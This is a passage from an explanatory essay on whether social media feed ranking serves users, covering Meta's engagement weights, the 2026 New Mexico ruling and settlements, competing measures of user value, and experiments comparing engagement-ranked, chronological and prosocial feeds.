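In a hypothetical example, a friend's holiday photo has a 40% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reshare, while a stranger's rumour has a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reshare. If only these two actions count, with original weights of 1 for a like and 30 for a reshare, the photo scores 0.55 and the rumour 0.65, so the rumour ranks first. With the reshare weight of 1.5 that Facebook adopted in 2020, the photo scores 0.41 and the rumour 0.08. The original reshare weight could therefore defeat its purpose.

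An auditor with only the 2018 rankings might have concluded that Facebook wanted viral posts. Later events suggest that this conclusion would have been partly wrong. After seeing how much harmful material went viral, the company cut the weight on reshares by 95%, though it kept the weight on comments high. These changes don't show whether Facebook was correcting an error or giving up only the weighting it could do without.

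Decisions about whether to launch a change are better evidence of what a platform optimises than rankings are. Managers see the change's measured effects on the things they care about before they decide, which leaves less room for prediction error. Each decision also applies to all users, so it can reveal more than many individual feeds. For example, to keep usage up, Facebook deployed the weaker version of its model for demoting posts that were "bad for the world".

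As an invented example, suppose the strong version would have cut views of these posts by 10% and visits by 0.2%, while the weak version cut views by 4% and left visits unchanged. By choosing the weak version, the company would have shown that it valued 0.2% of visits more than a further reduction of six percentage points in views. This sets a minimum for the weight it places on visits, as a conflict pair does. If outsiders knew the real figures for a few dozen of a company's launches, including some where it accepted fewer visits, they could put fairly narrow bounds on its priorities.

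There is, however, at least one known case to the contrary. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, it evidently didn't treat the early loss of watch time as decisive. But the change eventually benefited watch time too, so we can infer little about whether YouTube would accept a permanent loss for its users' sake.

### Internal documents in court

Companies seldom publish the reasons for their design decisions, but lawsuits can force them to disclose some. Unlike rankings, internal documents can show whether a company worked against its users knowingly or by mistake. For example, they may show that it kept a feature after staff reported that the feature worked against users.

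New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023. The case produced a detailed public record. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, the judge declared the two platforms a public nuisance. Their "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", he wrote, even where this damages teenagers' health and safety. Several pieces of evidence bear on what Meta was maximising:

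- A presentation from May 2020 contained a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent.
- A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a week behaved in ways associated with problematic use.
- A research presentation from June 2023 stated that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".
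- Witnesses described an internal report which, as early as 2018, had called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like".

Narayanan testified as an expert for the state. He told the court that Meta uses engagement-maximising recommendation for all users, including teenagers, and that it commonly judged changes by very short experiments. He also listed alternatives, such as asking people more often what they value.

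The 2023 sentence, which compares teenagers with adults, comes closest to a statement about weights, but it gives no numbers. The diagram shows that staff understood how notifications affect time spent, but not that anyone set ranking weights for that reason. The court's finding about purpose covers notifications, endless scroll and like counts as well as ranking. This evidence is good support for the claim that Meta designed for engagement and knew about some of the downsides for users, but we can't infer from it how much user value Meta would give up for a click.

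Meta describes its aims differently. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the service had become more sophisticated at using ranking to understand people's interests and connect them with content they would like. On this good-faith reading, Meta uses engagement to learn what people want. The reading is compatible with most of the documents, but it fits less well with the 2018 report, because a company that thinks a feature is "addictive-like" has reason to doubt that people's use of it shows what they want. Meta told the Los Angeles Times (*Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*, 2026) that it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal, that it works hard to keep people safe, and that it has been open about the difficulty of identifying harmful content.

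The court found that engagement was the purpose but did not order changes to the ranking. It called the state's requests about the algorithm "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It declined to restrict autoplay and endless scroll for similar reasons, and because restricting Meta but not rivals that use the same features could damage its business. Instead, it ordered Meta to stop most notifications to minors at night and during school hours, hide like counts from them by default, and limit their use to 90 hours a month across the two platforms.

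The order could help outsiders study the ranking. It requires Meta to keep its data library open to researchers, and university oversight boards, rather than Meta, will decide who qualifies to use it.

### The $567 million

The figure in headlines such as rawveg's *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (2026) comes from paragraph 121 of this order. The court told Meta to deposit $567 million in a fund to reduce the harm, with $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening and assessment, and $57 million for prevention, referrals and running the programme. This sum is separate from the $375 million in civil penalties that a jury imposed in March, at $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law.

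"Pays" overstates what had happened. In August, Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* said the fund would exist if the order took effect, and reported that Meta would appeal against the order as it had against the jury's verdict. The $25 billion penalty in Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) comes from a separate lawsuit over personal data that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained from Facebook. None of these amounts measures how far the ranking departs from what users want. The court based the $567 million on the estimated cost of services for young people.

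### Other cases and the dispute over harm

According to Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future*, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026 in a case that a young woman known as K.G.M. had brought over addictive design. The companies have to pay $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, two-thirds of it from Meta, and both are appealing. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, both testified. The case is a test for about 1,600 plaintiffs.

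The verdict is weaker evidence about objectives than the New Mexico findings are. A company can be negligent by failing to take reasonable care, whatever it was trying to maximise. The plaintiff's lawyers also had a reason to focus on design features in general, since Section 230 makes it hard to sue over content.

Much of the argument in these cases is about whether social media makes young people ill. In New Mexico, three of Meta's expert witnesses testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Meta also put in evidence a report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which lists other proposed explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health, including gun violence, poverty and isolation. The state's expert Zachary Ward estimated from a 2023 survey and the medical literature that one in ten New Mexicans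 aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they wouldn't have had without social media. Another of Meta's experts criticised his analysis.

The court sided with the state and called the approach of Meta's first three experts too restrictive, but their doubts have some merit. Ward adjusted for the other influences that the survey recorded, but unhappy teenagers may use social media more because they are unhappy, and survey data from a single year cannot easily show which came first. The judge also avoided the argument over the word "addiction", writing that the features make the apps very difficult to stop using, whatever one calls it.

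This dispute matters a great deal for damages but much less for identifying an objective, because a platform can maximise engagement and rank posts against its users' wishes without making anyone ill. Even if Meta's experts are right about the science, the 2023 statement about teenagers' ranking is still evidence of how Meta ranked posts for them.

A settlement ends a case without findings. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reported that on 26 August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay a coalition of states up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta denied the allegations. The agreement would let minors choose a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm. Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'* noted that the agreement still needed a federal court's approval and did not include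 New Mexico, Texas or Florida.

It would also require an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to talk to the states' attorneys general. If that access extends to ranking, the auditor could obtain what outside researchers lack: the candidate items that users were never shown, the predictions for each user, and the test results that managers had when they decided what to launch.

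## Choosing a measure of users' interests

An auditor who could see every candidate post and every prediction would still have to decide what the feed should have looked like. To call a ranking misaligned, the auditor must compare it with some measure of user value, and the available measures often give different results.

Suppose the cyclist spends an hour on the app on Tuesday evening and gives most of the posts four stars out of five. The next morning, she wishes she had gone to bed instead. She would want at least $40 to give up the app for a month. She was no happier on Tuesday than on Monday, when she didn't open it. If a friend got her to think carefully about her feed, she would ask for half as much politics. An auditor would approve of the feed based on her star ratings, but not based on what she said the next morning.

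### Ratings of single posts

The most direct approach is to show people posts from their own feeds and ask, for each one, whether they want to see more like it. A ranker also scores posts one at a time, so auditors can compare people's answers with its scores.

No one can rate everything, though. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) point out in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* that constant questions tire people and that a few ratings are hard to generalise to other content. Adding up ratings also ignores how the value of a post depends on what the user has just seen. If the cyclist rates every repair guide 5 and every race report 4, a ranking based on her ratings will give her ten guides in a row, although after the third she would rather have a race report.

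Kim and colleagues asked about the mix of posts instead. They showed American social media users aged 18 to 24 a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and gave them a minute to react as they normally would. The participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from sources with high reliability ratings, but didn't react to such posts any more often.

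The study can't show how common this gap is. The final sample had only 20 people, and Kim and colleagues turned away the four people who showed no gap because they wanted to interview people who had one. Their definition of a gap was also loose. It counted anyone who reacted to a low-quality post after giving that kind of content one coin or less, when an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins.

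### Looking back

People can also judge a feed afterwards, when they know what they gave up to read it. An enjoyable post may still have been a bad use of the evening, which a rating given immediately would not capture.

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, turn this idea into a formula for software that suggests places to go:

regret = value of the best option available − value of the recommended option

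If Tuesday's clips were worth 3 to the cyclist and an early night was worth 5, her regret is 2. Uğurel and Yabe also define a weaker test, which a recommendation passes if it probably leaves the user better off than doing nothing. The clips would pass it. Under the regret rule, the recommender makes no suggestion if every option's expected regret is too high. Uğurel and Yabe tested both rules on simulated travellers, because in real life nobody can observe what would have happened without the recommendation.

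A person answering a survey about regret has the same problem, since she has to imagine the evening she didn't have. The formula assumes she would otherwise have chosen the best option. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) offers evidence on what people do instead. In its randomised experiment, people who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election spent more time socialising with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. If the cyclist would have watched television on Tuesday, comparing the clips with an early night exaggerates the harm the app did her.

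Regret is hard to trace to a particular post. A user may like nearly everything she sees in an hour of scrolling and still regret the hour as a whole, which could mean that the feed should have ended sooner rather than shown her something else.

### What people would pay

Economists often measure value by asking how much someone would pay for something, or how much they would accept to give it up. This makes people weigh an app against everything else in their lives and shows how strongly they feel. If the researcher may actually pay them to give up the app, they also have a reason to answer honestly.

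But someone may ask a high price to give up an app because she has never tried living without it. In their experiment, Allcott and colleagues found that people valued Facebook less after four weeks without it and went on using it much less. They conclude that traditional measures may overstate how much people gain from Facebook. Habit could also raise the price, which would then partly measure how unpleasant it would be to stop. Kim and colleagues cite *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, on the role of habit and limited self-control in social media use.

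Other people's behaviour can also raise the price a user would ask to leave an app. Suppose 100 students each want $50 a month to leave on their own, because everyone else would keep making plans there. On this measure, the app is worth $5,000 a month to the group. But each student would also pay $10 a month to have all 100 leave, herself included, and on that measure the app costs the group $1,000 a month. The two answers are consistent because most of the $50 is compensation for being left out, which wouldn't happen if nobody used the app. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call such cases "collective traps" in a 2023 paper on people who use an app but would prefer that nobody did.

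These prices are for the whole app, including messages from friends and photos of their children. To price the ranking alone, a researcher could ask how much the cyclist would want to be paid to switch to a chronological feed for a month. Her answer would still reflect what she is used to, and a month with that feed might change it.

### Well-being scales

Researchers can ask people how they feel, rather than what they think of the app, and check whether this is related to how much they use it. People don't need to know how a feed affects them to answer, so this method can reveal effects they haven't noticed.

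The most detailed recent example is *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), which followed 479 people aged 14 to 18 in the Netherlands for 100 days in early 2023. Each evening, participants used their phones' screen-time records to report how long they had spent on their three main platforms. They also rated from 0 to 100 how happy, how satisfied with themselves and how close to their friends they had felt that day.

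With an average of 92 diaries per person, the researchers could estimate the relationship between time on social media and scores separately for each participant. For 60% of participants, more time on social media was associated with lower scores on at least two questions and higher scores on none. For another 13.6%, it was associated with lower scores on some questions and higher scores on others. Time on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram was associated with lower scores, while time on Snapchat and WhatsApp had neutral or positive associations.

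These are correlations, although in their abstract van der Wal and colleagues call social media a "notable contributor" to mental health problems. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, criticises such wording and quotes a footnote in the van der Wal paper that calls the study descriptive. A teenager may watch more TikTok because she had a bad day, and send more messages on Snapchat because she felt close to her friends. The pattern across platforms fits the idea that algorithmic feeds are worse for people than messaging. But the platforms also differ in whom people follow and what they post, and the study did not vary the ranking of any feed.

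The choice of measure can change whether social media appears to harm its users. Van der Wal and colleagues summarise earlier reviews that linked social media to slightly lower self-esteem, almost no difference in well-being, and moderately closer friendships. Happiness can also conflict with other things people care about. In the Facebook experiment, people who deactivated their accounts became happier and less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. Someone who wants to stay informed might reasonably accept feeling a bit worse.

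Well-being research is also slow. Bernard notes that at least two and a half years passed between the Dutch data collection and publication, during which platforms could have changed a great deal.

### Informed deliberation

Another standard, which Vendrov and Nixon favoured, is what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. It accounts for the fact that impulses and ignorance can mislead people, but still uses their own judgment to determine what is in their interests.

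The second part of the study by Kim and colleagues comes close to this. In hour-long interviews, the 20 participants each chose one of three invented people, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and discussed which values should guide that person's feed. They then ranked or rejected 15 posts, explaining their reasons as they went. Finally, the researchers showed them the same posts ordered by total engagement on Facebook.

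The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly generated feeds did, and had more trustworthy sources near the top. Most participants preferred their own versions. Eleven mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a value, seven mentioned relevance, and five mentioned entertainment. Their feeds also contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, which is some evidence against the worry that people would shut out opposing views if given the choice.

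The engagement ranking was the same for everyone and reflected a large crowd's reactions, so it is a poor stand-in for a personalised feed. Participants were also choosing for someone else. Kim and colleagues designed the task this way to make people less anxious about looking bad, but they acknowledge that people may reason differently about their own feeds.

Thinking carefully doesn't help users much if they lack relevant knowledge. Two participants wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but couldn't tell which news outlets were reliable, and ended up with a ranking similar to the engagement-based one. Someone could have told them about the outlets, but the result would then depend on who told them. The method is also expensive. Each interview took about an hour, cost $40 in payment to the participant, and produced an ordering of 15 posts.

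### Judging recommendations by choices

All these measures rely on asking people questions. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, instead value Netflix's recommender by the viewing it generates. They had data on two million American subscribers and about 7,000 titles. Their model uses a user's viewing history to estimate how attractive each title is to her, adds a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and predicts whether she will watch it, watch something else or watch nothing that day.

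Netflix recommends titles people would probably have watched anyway. To separate the effect of recommendations from users' existing preferences, the researchers used variation in what the system recommended to users with similar histories. They then tested the model against a randomised experiment that made some types of title more or less prominent. The predicted changes in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes.

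Zielnicki and colleagues used the model to estimate how much engagement, defined as the chance that a user watches anything in a day, would fall if Netflix replaced its recommender:

| Replacement | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, a standard personalised method from about 2015 | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

Simply showing a title to users explains little of the success of Netflix's recommender. The researchers compared people who received a recommendation for a title with average users who didn't. Only 6.8% of the difference in their viewing came from the boost that a recommendation would give for any user. Another 51.3% arose because Netflix had picked people who were already more likely to watch the title, and 41.9% because those people also responded more strongly to the recommendation.

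This is good evidence that the recommender finds things people will choose to watch. Zielnicki and colleagues expect higher retention to reflect greater benefit to users, but they explicitly decline to make precise claims about whether users are better off. Their model does not identify why a recommendation leads someone to watch. A recommendation may save the viewer a long search or tempt them to start a series at midnight, and the model records both cases as watching something instead of nothing.

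There are reasons to trust subscribers' choices more on Netflix than on a social media feed. Subscribers pay a fixed price and can cancel, and in Ichihashi and Kim's model such a business has little reason to make its service addictive. Choosing a film also takes longer than swiping. But five of the six researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor. None of the figures compares viewing with what subscribers later said about it.

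### Who answers, and what they say

Asking people has its own statistical problems. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 users whether their time on the app was well spent. In this invented case, heavy users are less satisfied and less likely to answer:

| | Users | Truly satisfied | Answers received | Satisfied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 400 | 100 (25%) | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Light users | 600 | 450 (75%) | 120 | 90 (75%) |
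| Everyone | 1,000 | 550 (55%) | 140 | 95 (68%) |

The survey gives a satisfaction rate of 68%, but the true rate is 55%. The platform knows how much each person uses the app, so it can correct this by weighting the two groups by their real sizes: 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 75% = 55%.

The correction fails if satisfaction affects who answers. Suppose 10 of the 100 satisfied heavy users reply, along with 10 of the 300 dissatisfied ones. Half of the heavy users who reply are then satisfied, and the weighted total comes to 65%. The platform could not detect this error from its logs, and surveying a million people would reduce random error but not this bias.

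Answers are also scarce. If the 1,000 users each saw 200 posts that day and the 140 who replied each rated one, the platform would have a rating for about one post in 1,400. It would have to predict the rest, probably from clicks and watch time, so it would again face the problems of interpreting engagement.

Small improvements in satisfaction are hard to detect. An A/B test needs about 39,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 56% at the usual 5% significance level. At the response rate in the example, that means asking nearly 280,000 people in each group. This helps explain why the platform employees who contributed to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues seldom saw ranking changes affect satisfaction in a typical experiment.

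Repeated surveys can get much higher response rates if researchers pay participants. The Dutch participants earned €1 for each diary, with bonuses for regular completion, and filled in 82.8% of the diaries on schedule. Illness caused some of the gaps, though, so even this survey probably missed some bad days.

An average can hide effects that cancel out. If a new ranking raises the happiness of 30% of users by 10 points on a 100-point scale, lowers it by 10 points for another 30% and leaves the rest unchanged, the average won't move. The effects of social media in general may also partly cancel out. An earlier study by some of the same Dutch researchers, which van der Wal and colleagues cite, estimated that the effect on well-being was negative for 28% of adolescents, positive for 26% and negligible for nearly half. Finding out who belongs to which group requires many answers from each person.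 According to Bernard, even with 100 days of diaries, the new study found no statistically reliable link between these patterns and participants' age, gender or how clear a sense of self they had.

People may also give answers that sound respectable. If half of users want celebrity gossip and one in five of them won't admit it, demand will appear to be 40% in a survey. A platform that trusted the survey would show too little gossip, and might mistake the clicks the survey didn't predict for a lack of self-control. Some of the apparent gap between what people say and what they do could therefore come from embarrassment. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this embarrassment by never labelling posts as low-quality or divisive in the coin task. They accept that this makes the answers noisier, since participants might be responding to something else about a post.

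### Behaviour, preference and value

Measures of users' interests disagree partly because they measure different things. Lerman argues that researchers often confuse behaviour, preferences and values. Behaviour is what people do, such as clicking. Preferences are internal, depend on the situation, and can differ between a quick reaction and a considered judgment. Values are tied to people's commitments and sense of identity, and can change over time, partly because of what an algorithm shows them.

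On Tuesday evening, the cyclist watched another clip. That matched her immediate preference, but on reflection she preferred sleep. She also values being a good neighbour, which might make her uneasy about a feed full of bike-lane quarrels, but neither her clicks nor her star ratings reveal this value. The Netflix study measures behaviour, post ratings measure preferences, and deliberation is meant to uncover reflective preferences and values. Well-being is distinct from behaviour, preferences and values, since people can feel better or worse without having wanted or chosen anything different.

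Lerman recommends combining these measures. Researchers would survey people about their considered preferences, collect data on well-being alongside behaviour, and follow the same people long enough to see whether their preferences drift. This would make it harder for a platform to look good by improving only one measure. When the measures conflict, such as when a new feed raises well-being but lowers news knowledge, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

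### The charge of paternalism

Optimising for most of these measures will sometimes mean showing people less of what they click on. Critics can object that this is paternalistic, because it overrides adults' choices for their own good. If the cyclist keeps opening the bike-lane quarrels, a company has no obvious right to decide that she really wants repair guides. A company that claims to know people's true interests could also use that claim to promote its own tastes or politics.

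The interviews by Kim and colleagues show how naturally people start deciding what is good for others. One participant ranked a post higher because the invented user ought to consider what most people think. Another thought that a feed shouldn't tell people what is right or wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that sliders for qualities such as trustworthiness could steer users towards the values of whoever designed them.

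One reply is that no feed can leave people's choices alone, because it has to put something first. Ranking by engagement gives more weight to what a user can't stop watching at two in the morning than to their regret at breakfast. This rebuts the claim that engagement ranking is neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular alternative.

Relying on the user's own judgment is a better defence. If the cyclist says on Sunday that she wants less politics, a feed that shows her less of it during the week overrides her impulses at her own request. She has to be able to find the setting and change her mind, and one participant complained that platforms hide such controls. Some critics would go further and have platforms just explain how the ranking works and let people decide for themselves. Lerman doubts that this is enough, because knowing that a feed is built to hold your attention doesn't stop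 it from doing so.

Many people don't know what they want from a feed, so some philosophers and economists propose correcting their preferences for bias or missing information. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that such corrections always bring in outside judgments, because someone has to decide what counts as full information and which circumstances disqualify a choice. For example, they have to decide whether to ignore what a user clicks on when she is lonely or has had two beers, even if it may seem obvious to ignore what she clicks on when she is exhausted.

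Edelman and colleagues would make these judgments explicit. They want systems to represent why people care about something, so that a wish for connection with friends isn't reduced to time spent scrolling. They say this can respect many ideas of a good life, because it restricts what can count as a value without saying which values anyone should hold. They distinguish values such as love, responsibility and community from tastes, passing fads and addictions, but someone whose favourite part of the day is half an hour of gossip might not want a system to count that as a mere taste. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as mostly theoretical so far.

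Lerman herself proposes limiting what platforms may optimise, which she presents as a decision about whose values the systems should serve. This is easier to criticise as paternalistic than following users' requests, but how much easier depends on the limit. A rule that autoplay must be off by default restricts the company and leaves the cyclist free to press play. The New Mexico court's cap of 90 hours a month restricts users directly, but it is easier to defend because it applies only to minors.

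The objection is strongest when experts choose a well-being scale and rank adults' feeds to raise their scores on it, and weakest when people state their own wishes and can withdraw them. But a user who never opens the settings gets the default the platform chose.

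## Experiments that compare engagement ranking with alternatives

X's default feed is algorithmic. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that 76% of the active American users they recruited used this feed. The other 24% used a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts they follow.

The fact that people stay with a default feed is weak evidence that it serves them. Researchers can collect posts from two feeds and ask the same person to rate them all, which shows what the ranking adds but not how it affects that person over time. To measure longer-term effects, they can randomly assign people to different feeds and compare the groups weeks or months later.

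### What Twitter's ranking added

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter (now X) over two weeks in February 2023. They preregistered the audit, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

The 806 participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a Chrome extension that opened the Twitter homepage behind a cover that hid it and copied the first ten tweets of the engagement-ranked timeline. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. The participant then answered questions about all the tweets, usually about twenty, mixed together in random order.

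For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how strongly the tweet made them feel each emotion. If the tweet concerned a political or social issue, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right, judged whether the author was hostile to a political group, and reported whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. The survey also asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

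Comparison with the chronological timeline controls for people's choice of accounts. If the cyclist follows angry people, both her timelines will be angry, and only the difference between them can be due to the ranking. The question about what she wants to see tests whether she may simply like the angriest tweets best and have no way to ask for them.

The 2023 preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, which has the same title, reports the effects of engagement ranking in standard deviations, relative to the chronological timeline:

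| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would mean a random tweet from the engagement timeline was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. Effects of 0.06 and −0.18 correspond to 52% and 45%, where 50% would mean no difference.

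The engagement timeline was also more partisan and contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 each). It left readers feeling worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). All the statistically significant results remained significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. The results were broadly similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than readers, labelled the tweets' politics and emotions, so the differences probably don't come only from readers misjudging authors they dislike.

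Milli and colleagues expected the engagement timeline to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether rankings keep users, and pleasant feelings should bring people back. Readers did feel happier (0.12), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The audit supports the fairly specific complaint that engagement ranking chose political tweets that people wanted less than those in the chronological timeline. Across all tweets, people rated the engagement timeline slightly higher, so the ranking presumably did better on other subjects. Earlier experiments inside Twitter had also found that people spend more time on the service with the engagement timeline. The audit didn't record which tweets people spent time on, so it can't show whether unwanted political tweets kept them on the site.

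Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, also found that the ranking favoured emotional tweets. But they noticed that Twitter eventually stopped recommending popular tweets, perhaps because it favoured recent discussions, so it wasn't simply promoting the tweets with the most engagement.

People's own habits account for some of what critics blame on ranking. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than 10 million posts with news links from seven platforms. When they compared links posted by the same person, those to the lowest-quality sites drew about 7% more likes and reshares than those to the highest-quality sites. The same pattern appeared on Mastodon, which doesn't rank posts by engagement. A chronological feed therefore wouldn't remove people's preference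 for low-quality news, though a ranker that learns from engagement can learn this preference and promote such links.

### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also used their participants' answers to simulate a different feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with the engagement timeline, the people who wrote the tweets in this feed seemed happier and less angry, sad and anxious, and readers felt that way too. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile.

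Nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by people on the other side, and nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. For example, the cyclist might reject a tweet mocking supporters of the bike lane but welcome one mocking its opponents, which would make her feed both less hostile and more one-sided.

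In the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues, users' stated preferences favoured their own racial or religious group less than their feed rankings did. On Twitter, people favoured their own political side even when they gave considered answers, which complicates the view that impulse is the main cause of division on social media. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly a considered preference. If so, a platform that faithfully follows users' stated wishes might still isolate them from people they disagree with.

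Choosing carefully between tweets with the same score may limit this. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores. If the cyclist says yes to 14 of her 20 tweets, there are 1,001 ways to choose ten that she would score equally. Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards a political group. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the user's own side or lowering the users' own scores for the selected tweets.

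The simulation was exploratory and had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had selected. A platform with a much larger pool might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome. Because nobody used the simulated feed, the study can't show whether people would have kept opening it.

### Switching the algorithm off and on

A tweet that makes someone feel worse about the other party may have no effect by the next day. To look for lasting effects, academics worked with Meta during the 2020 US election and published their main results in 2023. They gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In separate experiments, they showed users fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw, and people used the apps less. None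 of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

These null results might mean that ranking has little influence on politics, but Gauthier and colleagues proposed another explanation. An algorithm may lead people to follow new accounts, and they keep seeing those accounts after it is switched off. An experiment that only switches it off would then find no effect, even if switching it on had once changed people's politics.

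The researchers tested this on X in the summer of 2023. They needed no help from the company because X let users choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed. They randomly assigned people to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 were using the chronological feed when the study began and 3,759 were using the algorithmic one.

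Switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved people 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on an index of policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not produce a matching shift back. The index moved 0.02 standard deviations towards conservative positions, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

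A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for some participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Political activists supplied 27.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 21.5% in the chronological feed, while news outlets supplied 11.3%, compared with 26.7%. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

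The explanation isn't certain, because users had chosen their original feed before the experiment. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older and more often had a college degree. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the difference between switching on and switching off, but the groups may differ in ways nobody measured. The shift seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

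The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues bears on Russell's claim about preference shifts because it provides field evidence that a deployed feed can change people's opinions and the accounts they choose to see. It provides no evidence that the algorithm was optimised to produce these changes or that they helped it meet its objective. A more conservative opinion does not by itself make a user worse off, and the experiment found no significant effect on well-being.

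### Changing particular kinds of post

Switching feeds changes several things at once, including whose posts appear and how much news there is. A browser extension allows narrower tests. It intercepts the posts a platform sends, uses a language model to classify them, and reorders them before they reach the screen.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), used this method on X in the summer before the 2024 US election. They measured affective polarisation, or hostility towards the opposing party, by asking people how warmly they felt towards its supporters on a scale from 0 to 100. Their classifier checked posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. They counted a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of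 these, and about one post in ten did.

After three days without changes, the extension altered feeds for a week. In an experiment with 727 participants, pushing hostile posts down reduced exposure to them by 91%, and people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did. In a parallel experiment with 529 participants, the extension inserted hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Exposure rose by 23%, and warmth fell by 2.5 degrees. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first experiment and −4.79 to −0.17 for the second, so the true effects could be tiny. Still, the two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because warmth rose in one experiment and fell in the other, as predicted.

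In surveys shown in their feeds, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on 100-point scales. These effects were no longer significant in a survey after the experiment.

A much longer test followed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used an extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of five rankers, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

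- Uprank Bridging raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that contradicted common beliefs about Democrats and Republicans.
- Diverse Approval replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted both sides would find valuable.
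- Add News inserted stories on topics relevant to the user from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

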